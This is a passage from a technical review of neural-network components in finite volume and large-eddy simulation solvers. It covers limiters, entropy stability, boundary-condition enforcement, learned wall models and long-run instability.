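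In the example, any φ below 0.889 gives a positive density at the face, but φ = 0.88 leaves it at only 0.002, far lower than in any of the three cells. Positivity alone therefore does not prevent spurious ripples, as *Investigation of Shock-Capturing with Bound-Preserving Limiters for the Nonlinearly Stable Flux Reconstruction* (2025) also warns.

Barth and Jespersen's limiter of 1989 is stricter. It keeps every face value between the smallest and largest averages among the cell and its neighbours, here 0.1 and 1.0. If q̄ is the cell's average and δ is the change from its centre to a face at full slope, the condition is

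q_min ≤ q̄ + φδ ≤ q_max.

At the right-hand face δ is −0.225, so 0.2 − 0.225φ must be at least 0.1, which gives φ ≤ 0.444. At the left-hand face δ is +0.225, so 0.2 + 0.225φ must be at most 1.0, which gives φ ≤ 3.56. The factor must satisfy both conditions and never exceed 1, so its largest allowed value, φ_BJ, is 0.444.

| φ | Left face | Right face | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.425 | −0.025 | Negative density |
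| 0.88 | 0.398 | 0.002 | Positive, but a new minimum |
| 0.444 | 0.300 | 0.100 | The Barth–Jespersen limit |
| 0.2 | 0.245 | 0.155 | Safe |
| 0 | 0.200 | 0.200 | Safe, but only first-order accurate |

The classical limiter uses φ_BJ itself. But every value from 0 to φ_BJ is safe, so a network can choose freely within that interval.

### A jump that conserves everything and cannot exist

Burgers' equation has the flux u²/2. Suppose u is −1 in every cell to the left of some face and +1 in every cell to the right. The flux is then ½ on both sides. A code that averages the two adjacent fluxes gets ½ at every face, so the jump never changes. This conserves u exactly but gives the wrong solution. The fluid on the left moves left and the fluid on the right moves right, so the jump should open into a widening ramp. Liu, Li and colleagues (2024) note in *Entropy stable conservative flux form neural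 networks* that the Lax–Wendroff scheme, a classical second-order method that conserves exactly, sometimes converges to an unphysical solution. It would also leave this jump in place, because every term in its update contains a difference between neighbouring fluxes, which is zero here.

With +1 on the left and −1 on the right, the fluxes are again ½ everywhere and the jump again stays put. This time it is a genuine shock. Conservation cannot distinguish the two cases, so the solver needs an additional law:

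∂η/∂t + ∂q/∂x ≤ 0.

Here η is a convex function of the state, called an entropy, and q is its flux. For Burgers' equation, we can use η = u²/2 and q = u³/3. In the impossible jump, q is −⅓ on the left and +⅓ on the right, so entropy flows out at a rate of ⅔. The amount around the jump stays the same, so the jump must be creating entropy, which the law forbids. In the genuine shock, entropy flows in at the same rate and disappears, which the law allows. For a gas, the usual choice is η = −ρs, where s = ln p − γ ln ρ is the physical entropy up to constants. The minus sign means that η falls where physical entropy rises.

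McGreivy and Hakim's correction controls entropy only as a total over the domain. An entropy-stable scheme satisfies the inequality in every cell, so a surplus in one place cannot offset a violation in another. Suppose the code uses some other flux F at the face where u jumps from −1 to +1. Adding the rate of change of entropy in the two adjacent cells to the net entropy outflow gives a creation rate of 2F − ⅓, so the law requires F ≤ ⅙. Eitan Tadmor's standard recipe starts from an entropy-conservative flux, which creates no entropy (F = ⅙ here), and subtracts a dissipation term proportional to the jump, which can only destroy entropy.

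### Penalties in the training loss

Developers first tried to teach these properties through soft constraints. *A data-driven learned discretization approach in finite volume schemes* did this on rectangular grids, and de Romémont, Renac and colleagues (2025), in *Data-Driven Adaptive Gradient Recovery for Unstructured Finite Volume Computations*, extended the method to triangles. Their network adjusts the slopes, and their training loss includes two penalties:

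- max(0, entropy created in a cell)², averaged over the cells;
- max(0, new total variation − old total variation), where total variation is the sum of the absolute differences between neighbouring cells (0.9 for the three densities above).

Each penalty is zero as long as its law holds. de Romémont and colleagues report errors 20 to 60 percent lower than with classical slopes on the same grid. Their solver also contains a classical limiter, and they found it stable without the penalties. They added the penalties to suppress the remaining oscillations near shocks. The gain in accuracy is therefore little evidence that the penalties keep a solver safe.

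As with any soft constraint, nothing enforces these laws when the solver runs on a new flow. *Weak and entropy physics-informed neural networks for conservation laws*, a 2026 paper on a network that replaces a whole solver, reports that total variation stayed bounded in every experiment but that the penalty does not enforce the bound. *A data-driven learned discretization approach in finite volume schemes* notes that the bound need not hold for systems of equations or in several dimensions, so for gases the total variation penalty may also discourage a correct solution.

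### Bounds that the network cannot leave

*Guarantees by Construction for Learned Finite Volume Schemes on Steady Supersonic Flow* (Gueyffier, 2026) replaces the penalties with hard constraints. The solver uses triangular cells and a small network of 1,404 parameters, based on the design of de Romémont and colleagues. For each cell, the network takes twelve differences in density, velocity and pressure between the cell and its three neighbours, plus three angles that describe their positions, and returns four numbers.

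Three of these numbers adjust the gradient. Neighbouring triangles lie at arbitrary angles, so the code fits the gradient by weighted least squares, which requires inverting the matrix

M = Σ wⱼ(1 + αⱼ) dⱼdⱼᵀ.

Here dⱼ points from the cell's centre to that of neighbour j, wⱼ is a fixed positive weight, and αⱼ is the network's adjustment. A tanh function keeps αⱼ between −½ and ½, so the network can lower a neighbour's weight by up to half, for instance when a shock lies between the two cells, or raise it by up to half, but cannot reduce it to zero.

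This keeps M invertible. For any direction x,

xᵀMx = Σ wⱼ(1 + αⱼ)(x·dⱼ)²,

which is positive unless all three neighbours lie on one line through the cell's centre. If the network could set two weights to zero, one difference would remain, and a single difference cannot determine a gradient in two dimensions. The bounds also limit the condition number of M, which measures how strongly the fit can amplify errors. It can at most triple on any grid, and on Gueyffier's main test grid the worst value rose only from 10.1 to 14.2.

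The fourth number, λ, lies between 0 and 1, and the code sets φ = λφ_BJ. In the example with three densities, λ = ½ gives φ = 0.222 and a density of 0.15 at the right-hand face. No choice of network weights can lower that density below 0.1. The code then applies Zhang and Shu's scaling, followed by a second scaling that protects the intermediate state of the two-stage time step. Both can only shrink the slope further, so the earlier bounds still hold.

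Classical formulas supply the flux, the wall treatment and the time step. The flux follows Tadmor's recipe. *JAX-FVM* (de Romémont, 2026) describes a related solver, with no learned component, whose default flux follows the same recipe. Gueyffier bounded the network in advance, rather than checking each step afterwards and recomputing it where necessary, because only advance bounds make the network's own output safe.

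A looser version of the limiter tolerates overshoots up to K times the square of the cell size to preserve smooth peaks. The paper gives two conflicting values of K for its main tests, so it is unclear whether they used the strict interval. The choice does not affect positivity, which the separate scaling enforces, and Gueyffier found no negative states at any of the four values of K tried.

### What Gueyffier proves and what the tests only measure

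Gueyffier writes in the abstract that admissibility holds for every value of the weights. The proof establishes this for the reconstructed values at the faces, but it is incomplete for the new cell averages, which also depend on the flux and the time step.

The time step is

Δt = 0.3 × the smallest value of area/(perimeter × wave speed) over all cells.

This formula comes from a proof for first-order schemes with the Rusanov flux, which is the mean of the two adjacent fluxes minus dissipation based on the fastest wave. Gueyffier's solver uses sloping profiles and a different flux, so the proof does not cover it. To narrow this gap, Gueyffier splits the flux into a Rusanov part and a remainder, and argues that the bound still holds, with a somewhat shorter permitted step, if the remainder's effect on entropy is a fraction θ < 1 of the dissipation's. Over one complete run of 15,233 steps, θ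 peaked at 0.242. But this checks only one flow, and Gueyffier concedes that the condition is too weak to prove the conclusion. In a more direct test, the largest step that would keep all averages admissible was at least fourteen times the step taken in every state examined, which is a wide margin but not a proof.

Gueyffier then replaced the entropy-stable flux with the Rusanov flux and changed nothing else. After about 2,000 steps, one cell against a wall, in a pocket of near vacuum, became inadmissible. Its limiter was already zero, so the network had no influence on it. Gueyffier attributes the failure to the flux and the wall treatment. Evidently the time-step formula does not protect a second-order solver with walls by itself, even though it was derived for the Rusanov flux, and bounding the network is not enough to make the whole solver safe.

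The entropy inequality, too, is proved only for the first-order scheme, not for the sloping profiles or the learned limiter. Instead, every new version of the software must pass a test in which the total of η rises by no more than 10⁻¹⁰ during 200 steps of a flow with walls. Positivity is not a substitute for the entropy inequality, because a solver can keep every cell admissible while its kinetic energy grows and its lowest pressure collapses, until the run fails.

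The inequality also limits only errors that make physical entropy too low. In the main test, physical entropy jumps by about 0.30 where the flow turns the corner of a step, for purely numerical reasons. The inequality allows this excess, so the spurious layer persists along the wall behind the corner.

### Accuracy inside and outside the training flows

Gueyffier tested the solver on supersonic flow through a channel with an obstacle on its floor, either a step that continues to the outlet or a bump of finite length. Training used twelve flows at Mach 2 and Mach 3 (two and three times the speed of sound) on grids of about 2,000 cells. The baseline was the same solver with the network switched off: no adjustment to the gradient, and φ at the top of its interval. Gueyffier also enabled the two learned parts separately. These are the changes in error against a fine-grid solution:

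| Test flow | Learned gradient weights only | Learned limiter only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step from the training set, Mach 2 | +13.4% | +7.8% | +9.0% |
| Step with a new height and position, Mach 3 | −38.4% | −3.2% | −38.3% |
| Bump, Mach 3 | −28.8% | −3.2% | −28.7% |
| Step of a familiar shape, Mach 4 | +95.3% | +3.3% | +89.7% |

At Mach 5 the full network raised the error by 81 percent. No run with the entropy-stable flux produced a negative density or pressure, so a check for admissible states would not have flagged the Mach 4 or Mach 5 results. The learned solver's error at Mach 4, about 0.55 per cell, was larger than the 0.44 that Gueyffier measured with a standard smooth limiter and no network. The gradient weights suited flows at Mach 2 and 3, and the bounds limit how much the weights can harm positivity but not how much they can harm accuracy.

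Nearly all the gain comes from the gradient weights. Gueyffier concludes that the guarantee does not reduce accuracy, since it mainly restricts the limiter. But every version in the table stayed within its bounds, so the test does not show how accurate an unrestricted network would have been.

The improvement on the bump is also weaker evidence of generalisation than it seems. Gueyffier calls it an unseen obstacle type, but four of the twelve training flows contained bumps, and this bump's height, position, length and Mach number all occur among them, so at most the combination is new. The new step is a better test because neither its height nor its position appeared in training.

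The small loss of accuracy on a training flow is harder to interpret. The text puts it at 11 percent instead of 9, but the closing paragraph claims a gain there and at an unseen Mach number, which contradicts the paper's results. Gueyffier also reports that the direction of the effect varied between training runs on two of the four kinds of test. Longer training made this case worse, which suggests that reducing the training loss does not reliably reduce the error of the final flow.

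The gain also depends on the grid. The network reduced the error by 21.2 percent with 504 cells, 38.3 percent with 2,016 cells (the training size), and 12.4 percent with 8,064 cells. Its inputs are differences between neighbouring cells, which shrink as the cells do, so the inputs on another grid are unlike those it was trained on. Gueyffier retrained it on the finest of these grids, but the result was 9 percent less accurate than using no network. Retraining might still work, because that attempt used only one training flow instead of twelve.

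*Neural Network-Assisted Refinement of Traditional Schemes for One-Dimensional Scalar Conservation Laws* (2026) has a related limitation because it trains a separate limiter for each combination of grid and time step. These learned limiters beat the classical ones in most tests, but a classical limiter was more accurate over the longest run for smooth initial waves.

Gueyffier argues that the network improves accuracy with less computation than a finer grid would need. How much less is uncertain, because Gueyffier writes in one place that a single grid refinement reduces the error fourfold and in another that the reduction is by a factor of 2.21.

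### Networks that compute the flux itself

Gueyffier's network does not compute a flux, but other researchers learn the flux for systems whose governing equations are unknown. Liu, Li and colleagues put a learned flux function into the Kurganov–Tadmor scheme, a classical entropy-stable method with a limiter. In *Neural Entropy-Stable Conservative Flux Form Neural Networks for Learning Hyperbolic Conservation Laws*, Liu, Zhang and Gelb (2025) learn both the flux and the entropy η.

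Liu, Zhang and Gelb's entropy network is always convex, because its design keeps certain weights non-negative and uses only convex, non-decreasing activation functions. In a system of several equations, however, a convex function counts as an entropy only if it also satisfies a symmetry condition that links it to the flux. They impose this condition only as a soft constraint, through a penalty.

They describe the resulting flux as entropy-stable by Tadmor's theorem. The theorem requires an entropy-conservative flux, but their code approximates it by the mean of the learned fluxes on the two sides of the face. For the jump from −1 to +1, even if the network has learned u²/2 perfectly as both flux and entropy, the mean is ½ instead of ⅙, so the dissipation has to make up the difference. The dissipation lowers the flux by a, the estimated wave speed, so the entropy law requires a ≥ ⅓. For a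 single equation, the code takes a from the slope of the learned flux, which here gives the true speed of 1 and meets the condition. For systems of equations, such as those for a gas, another network supplies the speed. The design allows any positive value up to Δx/Δt, and nothing ensures that the value is large enough, so entropy stability for these systems depends on training.

For Burgers' equation, Liu, Zhang and Gelb trained their model on data up to time 0.1, when every solution was still smooth, and it predicted the later shock and its motion up to time 3. Their measure of entropy creation stayed at or below zero for all the starting conditions they tried, including some unlike the training data. But that measure uses the learned entropy, so it does not directly show that physical entropy behaves correctly.

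The additional freedom also made the model more sensitive to noise. It preserved the shock only when the noise in the training data was less than half the average size of the solution. The earlier method, which used a fixed classical scheme and a known entropy, tolerated twice as much noise. Liu, Zhang and Gelb leave a rigorous stability analysis to future work, and their flux has no step to keep density or pressure positive.

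## What happens to boundary conditions

Classical solvers impose boundary conditions exactly at every step. A learned component can break these conditions by changing the boundary values or by handling the flow next to a wall incorrectly. If the component supplies the boundary flux itself, there may be no known correct value to compare the flux with.

### How classical code imposes a boundary condition

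A Dirichlet condition fixes the value, such as 100 °C at the left end of a rod. A Neumann condition fixes the slope across the boundary and therefore the flux, which is zero at an insulated end. A Robin condition relates the value to the flux. For example, a rod end in contact with air loses heat in proportion to how much warmer it is than the air.

A finite volume code computes the flux at a face from the cells on both sides, but the outermost face has a cell on only one side. Many codes therefore add a ghost cell outside the domain and choose its value so that the ordinary flux formula gives the right result. Suppose the first cell of the rod is at 90° and the end should be at 100°. The code sets the ghost cell to 2 × 100 − 90 = 110, so the temperature at the face, which is the mean of the two cells, is exactly 100. At an insulated end, the ghost cell copies its neighbour's value to make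 the flux zero, or the code skips the ghost cell and sets F = 0 directly.

At a solid wall, the ghost cell holds a mirror state, which has the same density ρ and pressure as the gas next to the wall but the velocity v normal to the wall reversed. The mass fluxes on the two sides, ρv and −ρv, average to zero. The dissipation term in the Rusanov mass flux is also zero, because it is proportional to the jump in density. No mass therefore crosses the wall, whatever ρ and v are. For a viscous fluid, which sticks to the wall, the code also reverses the velocity along the wall.

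A boundary condition is certified if a program can compare the output with the written specification and confirm that they match to within rounding. For the rod, the specification is a temperature of 100 at the left face and a flux of 0 at the right face. Unlike a test of accuracy, this check needs no reference solution, but it does need the solver's own formula for the face value. The first cell's average temperature is 90, which is not a violation because the condition applies at the face, not to the cell average.

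### Correctors that undo the boundary treatment

A corrector, u = u\* + N(u\*), treats the cells next to a boundary like any others. Some codes store temperatures at points, so the temperature at the end of a rod is one entry in the array. If that end is meant to be held at 100° and the network adds 0.3° everywhere, the end is at 100.3°. The code can reset it to 100°, but the neighbouring point is still 0.3° too warm. With points one centimetre apart, this changes the temperature gradient at the end by 0.3° per centimetre, so the heat flux there is wrong even though the temperature is right.

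Incompressible flow must also have equal inflow and outflow in every cell, which the pressure solve enforces by projecting the velocities. Suppose a cell in a narrow channel has velocity 2 at its left and right faces after the projection. If a corrector then raises the right-hand velocity to 2.1, 5 percent more fluid leaves the cell than enters it. If a face lies on a wall and the corrector changes the velocity there from 0 to 0.1, fluid leaks through the wall.

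How much a network's correction damages the boundary conditions depends on whether it is applied before or after the classical solver step. Um and colleagues apply their network first, so the solver's own boundary code and pressure solve run afterwards. A code that applies the network last has to run both again after the correction. The extra pressure projection takes time and changes the network's correction, so the solver used in training should include it too.

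### Learned stencils next to a wall

The stencil of a learned flux includes several cells on either side of a face. If it includes two on each side, the first face inside the domain needs a value from beyond the wall. A ghost cell can supply that value, but the resulting pattern may be rare in the network's training data. Suppose a fluid moves along a wall at speeds of 4, 6 and 7 in the first three cells. The mirror rule sets the ghost cell to −4, so the network's input is −4, 4, 6, 7. Training data from turbulence far from any wall would include few profiles with this jump of 8 between the first two values.

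Classical formulas have the same problem, but a numerical analyst can derive a one-sided formula for the cells near the wall and find its order of accuracy by Taylor expansion. A learned formula is guaranteed to satisfy only its hard constraints there. For instance, the fixed transformation of Bar-Sinai and colleagues would still give the right slope for a straight-line profile, but its accuracy on any other profile depends on the training data.

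Many of the founding studies could not have detected this problem. Bar-Sinai and colleagues and Kochkov and colleagues tested their solvers on periodic domains, which have no boundary cells because whatever leaves on one side re-enters on the other. Um and colleagues were an exception, since they included flow past an obstacle. More recent learned schemes run with walls, inlets and outlets, but the boundary treatment often remains classical, as in Gueyffier's solver for supersonic channels. The fluxes across open boundaries are also uncertain, a difficulty that McGreivy and Hakim encountered.

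### Building a fixed value into the output

A developer can turn a Dirichlet condition into a hard constraint by writing the solution as

u(x) = g(x) + φ(x) N(x).

Writing the solution as u = g + φN enforces the boundary values exactly. Here g is any function with the prescribed values on the boundary, φ is zero on the boundary and positive inside, and N is the network's output. Since φN is zero on the boundary, u = g there whatever the network's parameters are. *Adaptive Hard–Soft Physics-Informed Neural Networks for Robust Boundary-Constrained PDE Solving* (Nguyen, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) uses φ = x(1 − x) on an interval and x(1 − x)y(1 − y) on a square. The alternative is to add a boundary penalty to the training loss, but its weight is hard to choose. Nguyen and colleagues explain that a small weight lets the boundary values drift even when the equation's residual is small, while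 a large one dominates the training and slows it down.

The formula guarantees less than it may seem to. Take a rod with a fixed temperature at x = 0, and let φ = x. Differentiating gives u′(x) = g′(x) + N(x) + xN′(x), so at the end

u(0) = g(0) and u′(0) = g′(0) + N(0).

The end temperature is exact, but the heat flux is not fixed, because the slope at the end includes N(0), which depends on the network's weights. Suppose the true temperature is 100 − 40x and the developer chooses g = 100. The network should then return −40. If it returns −50 near the end, the temperature at the end is still exactly 100°, but the heat flow into the rod is 25 percent too high. Similarly, a simulation can hold the air still at the surface of a wing and still get the friction wrong, because friction depends on the slope of the velocity.

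The construction also works for a corrector in a hybrid solver. If the classical state u\* meets the boundary condition, so does u\* + φN(u\*). For incompressible flow, however, the code must repeat the projection after adding φN(u\*), because this term can make a cell's inflow and outflow unequal.

In *Neural-operator element method*, Ouyang, Shin and colleagues (2025) needed the same formula inside the domain. Their hybrid solver uses finite elements, which are small regions that each represent the solution with a simple function. Where an accurate result would take many such elements, they substitute one large element whose solution comes from a network. The network takes the solution along the element's border as input and returns the solution inside. In their introductory example, on the interval from 0 to 3, ordinary elements cover the first and last thirds, so the network's element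 doesn't touch the outer boundary. Classical code handles the fixed value at one end and the fixed slope at the other.

The network's output should match the neighbouring elements along the border. Ouyang and colleagues write that this requires a hard constraint in principle, but that constructing g and φ takes a lot of work. They got satisfactory results in tests with soft constraints, and one two-dimensional test ran about 14 times faster than ordinary finite elements. Without the hard constraint, however, the solution can jump between elements. Discontinuous Galerkin methods also allow such jumps, but they couple the elements through fluxes.

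### Fixed slopes and the problem with corners

In a finite volume code a fixed flux is easy to protect, because the code can write the number into the boundary face after the network has run. It is harder when the network returns the solution as a function, since the formula must then fix the slope and leave the value free. Göschel, Götschel and Ruprecht (2025), in *Enforcing Boundary Conditions for Physics-Informed Neural Operators*, study this for networks that replace a whole solver. They start from a formula by Sukumar and Srivastava, which for a Robin condition at the end x = 0 of a rod becomes

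u = Ψ₁ − xΨ₁′ + x(cΨ₁ − h) + x²Ψ₂.

The network returns the functions Ψ₁ and Ψ₂, and c and h are given numbers. The condition is −u′(0) + cu(0) = h, with a minus sign because the outward direction at x = 0 is towards negative x. At that point only the first term remains, so u(0) = Ψ₁(0), which the network can set freely. In u′(0), the second term cancels Ψ₁′(0), the third contributes cΨ₁(0) − h, and the fourth contributes nothing because of its x² factor. This leaves u′(0) = cu(0) − h, as the condition requires. Setting c = 0 gives a Neumann condition.

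In two dimensions, a function φ replaces x. It must be zero on its part of the boundary, positive everywhere else in the domain, and rise at a rate of one per unit of distance from the boundary. These requirements can contradict each other at a corner. Suppose φ must be zero on one of the two walls that meet at the corner jutting into an L-shaped room. In front of this wall, φ rises with distance, but past the corner, part of the room lies behind the line of the wall. If φ is smooth at the corner, it has to keep falling across that line and become negative where it must be positive, so no smooth φ can meet all the requirements.

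The usual construction of φ is not smooth at the corners, even on a square. Göschel and colleagues tried it on a simple problem with zero slope on all four sides, and instabilities at the corners spoiled the solution.

They propose two remedies, both of which divide φ's work between two functions. One function stays positive inside the domain and blends the formulas for the separate sides. The other has the required slope at its own side but may be negative elsewhere. The remedies differ in the formula for each side:

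- Generalized local solution structures (GLSS) keep the formula above. Additional learned functions supply the values at the corners, because otherwise the formulas for two adjoining sides could disagree there and the solution would jump.
- Orthogonal projection (OP) requires straight sides. The code drops a perpendicular from each point to the line of the side and evaluates the network's function at its foot. The function then has no slope in the perpendicular direction, and the code adds the prescribed one.

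Göschel and colleagues tested both on flow through a porous material in an L-shaped domain, with two sides of each boundary type. They either trained one network on 400 problems and tested it on 100 others, or trained a new network for each of the 100. These are the errors against the exact solution:

| Boundary treatment | One network: average | One network: worst | New networks: average | New networks: worst |
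|---|---|---|---|---|
| All conditions soft | 0.05 | 0.28 | 0.13 | 0.64 |
| Only fixed values hard | 0.03 | 0.17 | 0.09 | 0.17 |
| GLSS | 0.03 | 0.27 | 0.02 | 0.08 |
| OP | 0.02 | 0.06 | 0.04 | 0.11 |

The hard constraints helped most in the worst cases, although GLSS with a single network did hardly better there than soft constraints. In a second test, flow past a cylinder, both remedies gave the drag to within 1 percent. The error was 16 percent with soft constraints and 32 percent when only the fixed values were enforced exactly, so enforcing some of the conditions exactly can be worse than enforcing none exactly. Every method predicted the lift poorly. The reference value is 0.0106, but OP gave 0.0024, the soft version gave 0.38, and GLSS gave −0.0058, which has the wrong sign even though GLSS enforces the boundary conditions exactly.

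Both remedies have so far been limited to two dimensions, and they increased the time per prediction by up to about 30 percent. The cancellation in the GLSS formula requires the exact slope of Ψ₁, but the code estimates slopes by finite differences, so the computed field meets a slope condition only to the accuracy of those differences.

### A violation that the test error missed

The Green's function network that Huang and colleagues rebuilt shows that a network can have a test error of only 1.1 × 10⁻⁷ and still be far from satisfying the boundary conditions. It predicts the solution by integrating the source against a learned kernel K(x, y), which should equal the response at x to a point source at y. The test problem was a 1 by 1 by 0.3 box with the solution fixed at zero on its surface. K must therefore be zero whenever x is on the surface, and swapping x and y must leave K unchanged.

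When x or y was on the surface, however, the learned kernel reached values about as large as its interior maximum. Its symmetry error was about 0.18 instead of zero, and it differed from the true Green's function by about 47 percent. The true function has a sharp peak above 2 at the source, whereas the learned kernel was a broad bump about 0.4 high. Every training run gave the same pattern.

The test error is probably low because a smooth source averages the kernel over many points, and very different kernels can have nearly the same averages. An engineer could not rely on this network for the response to a concentrated source near the surface. Evaluating the kernel on the surface revealed the fault, which did not show up in the test error.

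### Learned wall models

Large-eddy simulation computes the large eddies of a turbulent flow on the grid and uses a closure for the smaller ones. A wall model usually supplies the friction at walls. The code can still set the mass flux through the wall to zero, but friction is a momentum flux whose correct value is unknown.

The standard classical model assumes that velocity grows with the logarithm of distance from the wall. If u₁ is the velocity at distance n₁ and ν the viscosity of the fluid divided by its density, the model solves

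u₁/u_τ = (1/0.41) ln(n₁u_τ/ν) + 5

for u_τ and returns the wall stress τ = ρu_τ². Suppose air moves at 20 metres per second one centimetre from a wall. A straight-line velocity profile would give a stress of 0.036 pascals, but the logarithmic law gives about 1.1, roughly thirty times as much. The law holds for steady turbulent flow along a flat wall with little change in pressure. It breaks down where the flow separates, that is, detaches from the wall, as it does over a stalling wing.

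Networks can use more information. *A features-embedded-learning immersed boundary model for large-eddy simulation of turbulent flows* (2025) uses the flow at three points off the wall, because in separated flow a single velocity does not determine the stress. Ling, Hayat and colleagues (2025), in *General-purpose Data-driven Wall Model for Low-speed Flows Part I*, use two velocities and the pressure gradient. Their code makes these inputs dimensionless, so the result does not depend on the units. It also points the stress along the nearby flow, so the direction of the stress does not depend on the weights, although its size still does.

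Ling and colleagues trained the network on 67 simple flows and tested it offline on 140, including those 67. It beat the classical model in 90 percent of the cases, and its error stayed below 20 percent in 98 percent of them. The online tests were less favourable:

| Online test | Learned wall model | Classical wall model |
|---|---|---|
| Channel, with nudging | Stress error 0.05–2.0% | 0.8–1.1% |
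| Slowing flow along a plate, with nudging | 0–7% | 10–18% |
| Three-dimensional bump | No separation | Very small separated region |
| Aircraft near and beyond stall | Forces far from the reference | Forces far from the reference |

Nudging adds a force that pushes the average velocity towards the known answer, so the wall model receives nearly correct inputs. An engineer with a new design has no known answer to nudge towards. The plate test also repeated the geometry of a training case. The bump and the aircraft are therefore the more realistic tests, although both models did well on the aircraft at a low angle of attack.

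Ling and colleagues attribute the failures mainly to the closure away from the wall, which gives the wall model a wrong velocity profile. Their evidence is good for the bump, where the results improved substantially when they changed the closure and kept the same wall model. They had not yet run this test for the aircraft. Either way, a guarantee for the wall model alone would not have prevented the failures.

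A developer can also give the network a smaller role. In *Differentiable Hybrid Neural-CFD Modelling of Wall-Bounded Turbulence* (2026), the network supplies only the fluctuations around a mean stress set by a classical scaling law, so the mean is as reliable as that law. The resulting stress field was closer to the reference than those of two baseline models, though it did not fully capture the long streaks that form near a wall. *A hybrid framework integrating physics-informed neural operators with conventional methods for turbulence* (2026) instead uses a network for the flow and a classical model for the wall stress. Adding the wall model made long runs more accurate than those of two purely data-driven baselines.

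### Confidence scores for wall models

Nobody can check a learned wall stress against a specification, so some developers have the model output a score for how closely its inputs resemble the training data. In *Machine learning building-block-flow wall model for large-eddy simulation* (2022), a classifier compares the local flow with the simple flows in the training data, and the score is low if none of them matches. *Machine-learning wall-model large-eddy simulation accounting for isotropic roughness under local equilibrium* (2024) added a score for unfamiliar rough surfaces, based on a Gaussian process, a statistical method whose uncertainty grows with distance from the data. *General-purpose Data-driven Wall Model for Low-speed Flows Part II* describes plans to give Ling and colleagues' model a score too, along with a second network that estimates the error and can correct the stress.

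Ma and Lozano-Durán (2026) report the most extensive test in *Machine-learning wall model of large-eddy simulation for low- and high-speed flows*. They trained a model for rough walls on 372 detailed simulations of channel flow at up to 3.3 times the speed of sound. In offline tests on 110 channel flows, its errors were below 4 percent. When it ran inside a flow solver, it was typically within 10 percent for friction and 15 percent for heat flux. Its confidence score was high for the channels and a turbine blade. On a supersonic ramp and three blunt bodies in hypersonic flow, the errors in the extra heating from roughness ranged from 0 to 20 percent, and the confidence score dropped in the cases with the largest errors.

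The score fell where an engineer would have needed a warning, which is encouraging. But too few of the test flows differed strongly from the training channels to estimate how often a bad prediction would keep a high score. The score also does not give a definite error size, and it depends on inputs from the solver that may be wrong. If a poor closure keeps the flow attached where it should separate, as in Ling and colleagues' bump test, the wall model may receive the profile of an ordinary attached flow and assign high confidence to a stress that is wrong for the real flow.

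## Why small learned errors can grow until the run fails

A hybrid solver calls its network at every time step, and each output becomes part of the network's next input. An error that is harmless in one step can therefore grow over thousands of steps until the run fails. Strictly, a solver is stable if the size of the solution stays below a limit that does not depend on the grid or the time step. Developers who test hybrid solvers usually use a weaker definition, that a particular run finished without blowing up.

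A solver can be stable in either sense even if two nearly identical runs drift apart. In a chaotic system such as the weather, the exact equations amplify small differences, so two forecasts that start almost alike will disagree after a few weeks. Both forecasts will still have realistic wind speeds, whereas in an unstable solver the values grow without limit.

### How 0.2 percent per step decides the outcome

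Suppose the temperature field contains a faint ripple that alternates from cell to cell, and the classical scheme multiplies its height by 0.999 at every step. After 10,000 steps, the ripple is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.00005, of its original height. If a neural network adds back 0.2 percent of the ripple's height at each step, the factor becomes 1.001, and after 10,000 steps the ripple is about 22,000 times its original height. A ripple that began at a millionth of a degree is then 0.02 degrees high, which is still easy to overlook, but after another 10,000 steps it is 480 degrees high.

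The network also makes new errors as the run goes on. If every step adds an error ε and multiplies the existing error by g, the total after k steps is

ε(1 + g + g² + … + gᵏ⁻¹) = ε(gᵏ − 1)/(g − 1).

| Growth factor g | Total error after 10,000 steps |
|---|---|
| 0.999 | 1,000 ε |
| 1 | 10,000 ε |
| 1.001 | 22 million ε |

Old errors fade and the total error levels off if each time step multiplies the existing error by a factor below 1, but when that factor is above 1, the error keeps growing and even an extremely accurate network only delays the failure.

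A network can thus destabilise a solver by changing how strongly the solver amplifies disturbances. Ordinary training does little to prevent this, because the training states contain almost no cell-to-cell ripple. A network can have low error on all of them and still respond wrongly to a ripple.

A run can also fail because the network's own errors move the solution away from the training data, as Um and colleagues explained. The network is less accurate there, so ε grows too. The two causes reinforce each other, because a growing ripple makes the field less like the training data. In *Energy-Conserving Neural Network Closure Model for Long-Time Accurate and Stable LES*, van Gastelen, Edeling and Sanderse (2025) observed such a sequence in two-dimensional turbulence. On the finer of their coarse grids, unconstrained networks at first reproduced the flow's energy better than any other closure.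 Noise then built up at the smallest scales, and many of the runs suddenly failed.

### Training over many steps

The usual remedy is to train the network inside the solver, as Um and colleagues did. The developer runs the hybrid solver for several steps, compares each state with a reference solution, and adjusts the weights to reduce the combined error. This requires a differentiable solver, one that can compute how its result changes with the network's output. The program must also store the network's intermediate results for every step, so memory limits how many steps training can cover.

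Long training runs can also blow up while the network is still inaccurate. In *INC*, Wei, List and colleagues (2025) therefore trained a corrector for flow past an obstacle first over 2 steps at a time and later over 8. Across their experiments, test runs were typically about 100 times as long as training runs.

Slow error growth hardly shows up in a short training run. A factor of 1.001 per step enlarges a disturbance by only 0.5 percent over 5 steps, and by 3 percent over the 32 steps that Kochkov and colleagues used. Neither increase changes the loss much, but growth at this rate eventually makes the run fail. Van Gastelen and colleagues trained over 5 steps and tested over 5,000, and several of their unconstrained networks became unstable. They also cite earlier studies in which training over more steps helped, but only up to a number of steps that depends on how chaotic the flow is.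 In another study, adding noise to the training data delayed the instability but did not prevent it.

### Equal offline scores, very different runs

Offline tests can also mislead for a reason unrelated to accumulated errors. To train a closure for large-eddy simulation, developers usually start from a very fine simulation and average it over blocks of cells to imitate a coarse grid. They can then calculate the exact sub-grid stress for each averaged flow, and the offline test measures how well the network reproduces it. Wu and Lele (2025), in *Addressing A Posteriori Performance Degradation in Neural Network Subgrid Stress Models*, trained a family of networks, each with about 24,000 parameters, and ran them in two solvers. The table gives results for turbulence in a periodic box, using the solver that represents the flow as a sum of waves. The last column gives the error in the energy spectrum,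 which describes how kinetic energy is divided among eddies of different sizes.

| Network | Offline stress error | Offline correlation | Online spectrum error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five inputs, one kind of averaging | 0.751 | 0.660 | 18.87 |
| The same with extra normalisation layers | 0.750 | 0.661 | 5.56 |
| Three inputs, one kind of averaging | 0.751 | 0.660 | 4.34 |
| Five inputs, two kinds of averaging | 0.772 | 0.636 | 4.00 |

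The first three networks score almost the same offline, yet the first network's online error is more than four times the third's. The network with the worst offline scores did best online. In the other solver, which uses a different numerical method, the first network's spectrum error rose to 32.58. In a channel flow, the same network failed completely and produced choppy, unphysical velocities.

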